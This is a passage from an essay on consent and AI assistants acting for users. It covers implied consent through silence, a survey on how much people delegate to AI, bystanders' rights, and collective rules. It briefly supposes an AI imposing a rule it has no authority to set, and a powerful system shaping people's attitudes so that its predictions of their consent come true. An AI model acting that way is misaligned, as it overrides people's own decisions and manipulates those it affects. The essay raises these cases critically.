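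The assistant could also tell her that it will send the letter at five unless she objects. If she has agreed to work this way and has seen the message, her silence can express a decision. If she is on a plane with her phone off, her silence is no more a decision than failing to untick a pre-ticked box she never noticed.

People differ in how much they want to hand over to AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI. Each considered nine imaginary tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and chose how much of each task an AI should do if it could do all of it. In 15.0% of the answers, people wanted the AI to do the entire task, and in 16.0% they wanted it to do none. For communication, 25.3% chose the entire task, compared with 10.0% for mental health and emotional support, where 31.8% chose none.

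The question assumed that the AI could do the whole task, so people who wanted to keep part of it presumably had a reason other than doubt about its ability. But the question didn't assume that the AI would know what they wanted. People who trusted the AI more also wanted it to do more, so some people might answer differently if it could reliably predict what they wanted.

Participants who wanted some help also described how the AI should give it. One wanted it to arrange appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and say that participants often favoured it. Their own count gives weaker support, since only 8.8% of the usable descriptions explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the person. Participants may have taken their final say for granted, or they may care about it less than philosophers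 do.

Either way, survey results can't authorise an assistant to act for a particular person. Marta can tell her assistant what she wants to delegate.

### People who never dealt with the assistant

Marta's sister Eva appears in two of the photographs and has never used the assistant. If Eva has a claim that nobody share those pictures without her agreement, Marta can't waive it for her. OpenAI's chain of command doesn't help either. It determines which instructions a model should follow, but no instruction from the company, a developer or a user can release anyone from a duty to Eva.

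Demski saw that bystanders were a problem for his proposal, since an AI can't get consent from all of humanity. He suggested that it might need consent only from the people an action affects, but he wasn't sure how to work this out. Even that requirement is too strict. If the assistant buys the last two concert tickets for Marta, it affects the next person in the queue, but that person had no right to the tickets and so has no permission to give. The assistant needs a bystander's consent only for acts that would otherwise wrong them, such as reading their letters or using their property. When it can't ask, it can usually avoid those acts.

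Other decisions, such as how late people may play loud music, affect a whole town, and no single resident can settle them by waiving a right. An AI system could help find a fair rule by simulating what the residents would agree to. But a good proposal doesn't give the system the authority to impose it, just as, on Enoch's view, hypothetical consent doesn't give a state authority over its citizens. The town council could vote on the proposal instead.

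Levine and colleagues discuss a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. All the neighbours affected by a New Year's Eve party have agreed to let it run late, and an AI system that knew this could justify an exception to the ban. The case for an exception is convincing because the neighbours actually agreed. If the system had only predicted their agreement, the hosts could still have asked them.

Bystanders have more reason to worry as AI systems become more powerful. *Consent across power differentials* mentions colonisers who claimed to be civilising people for their own good and argues that a hard problem remains even when the powerful side means well. A system that influenced what millions of people read could change what they would agree to. Its predictions of their consent might then be correct because it had helped produce the attitudes it predicted.
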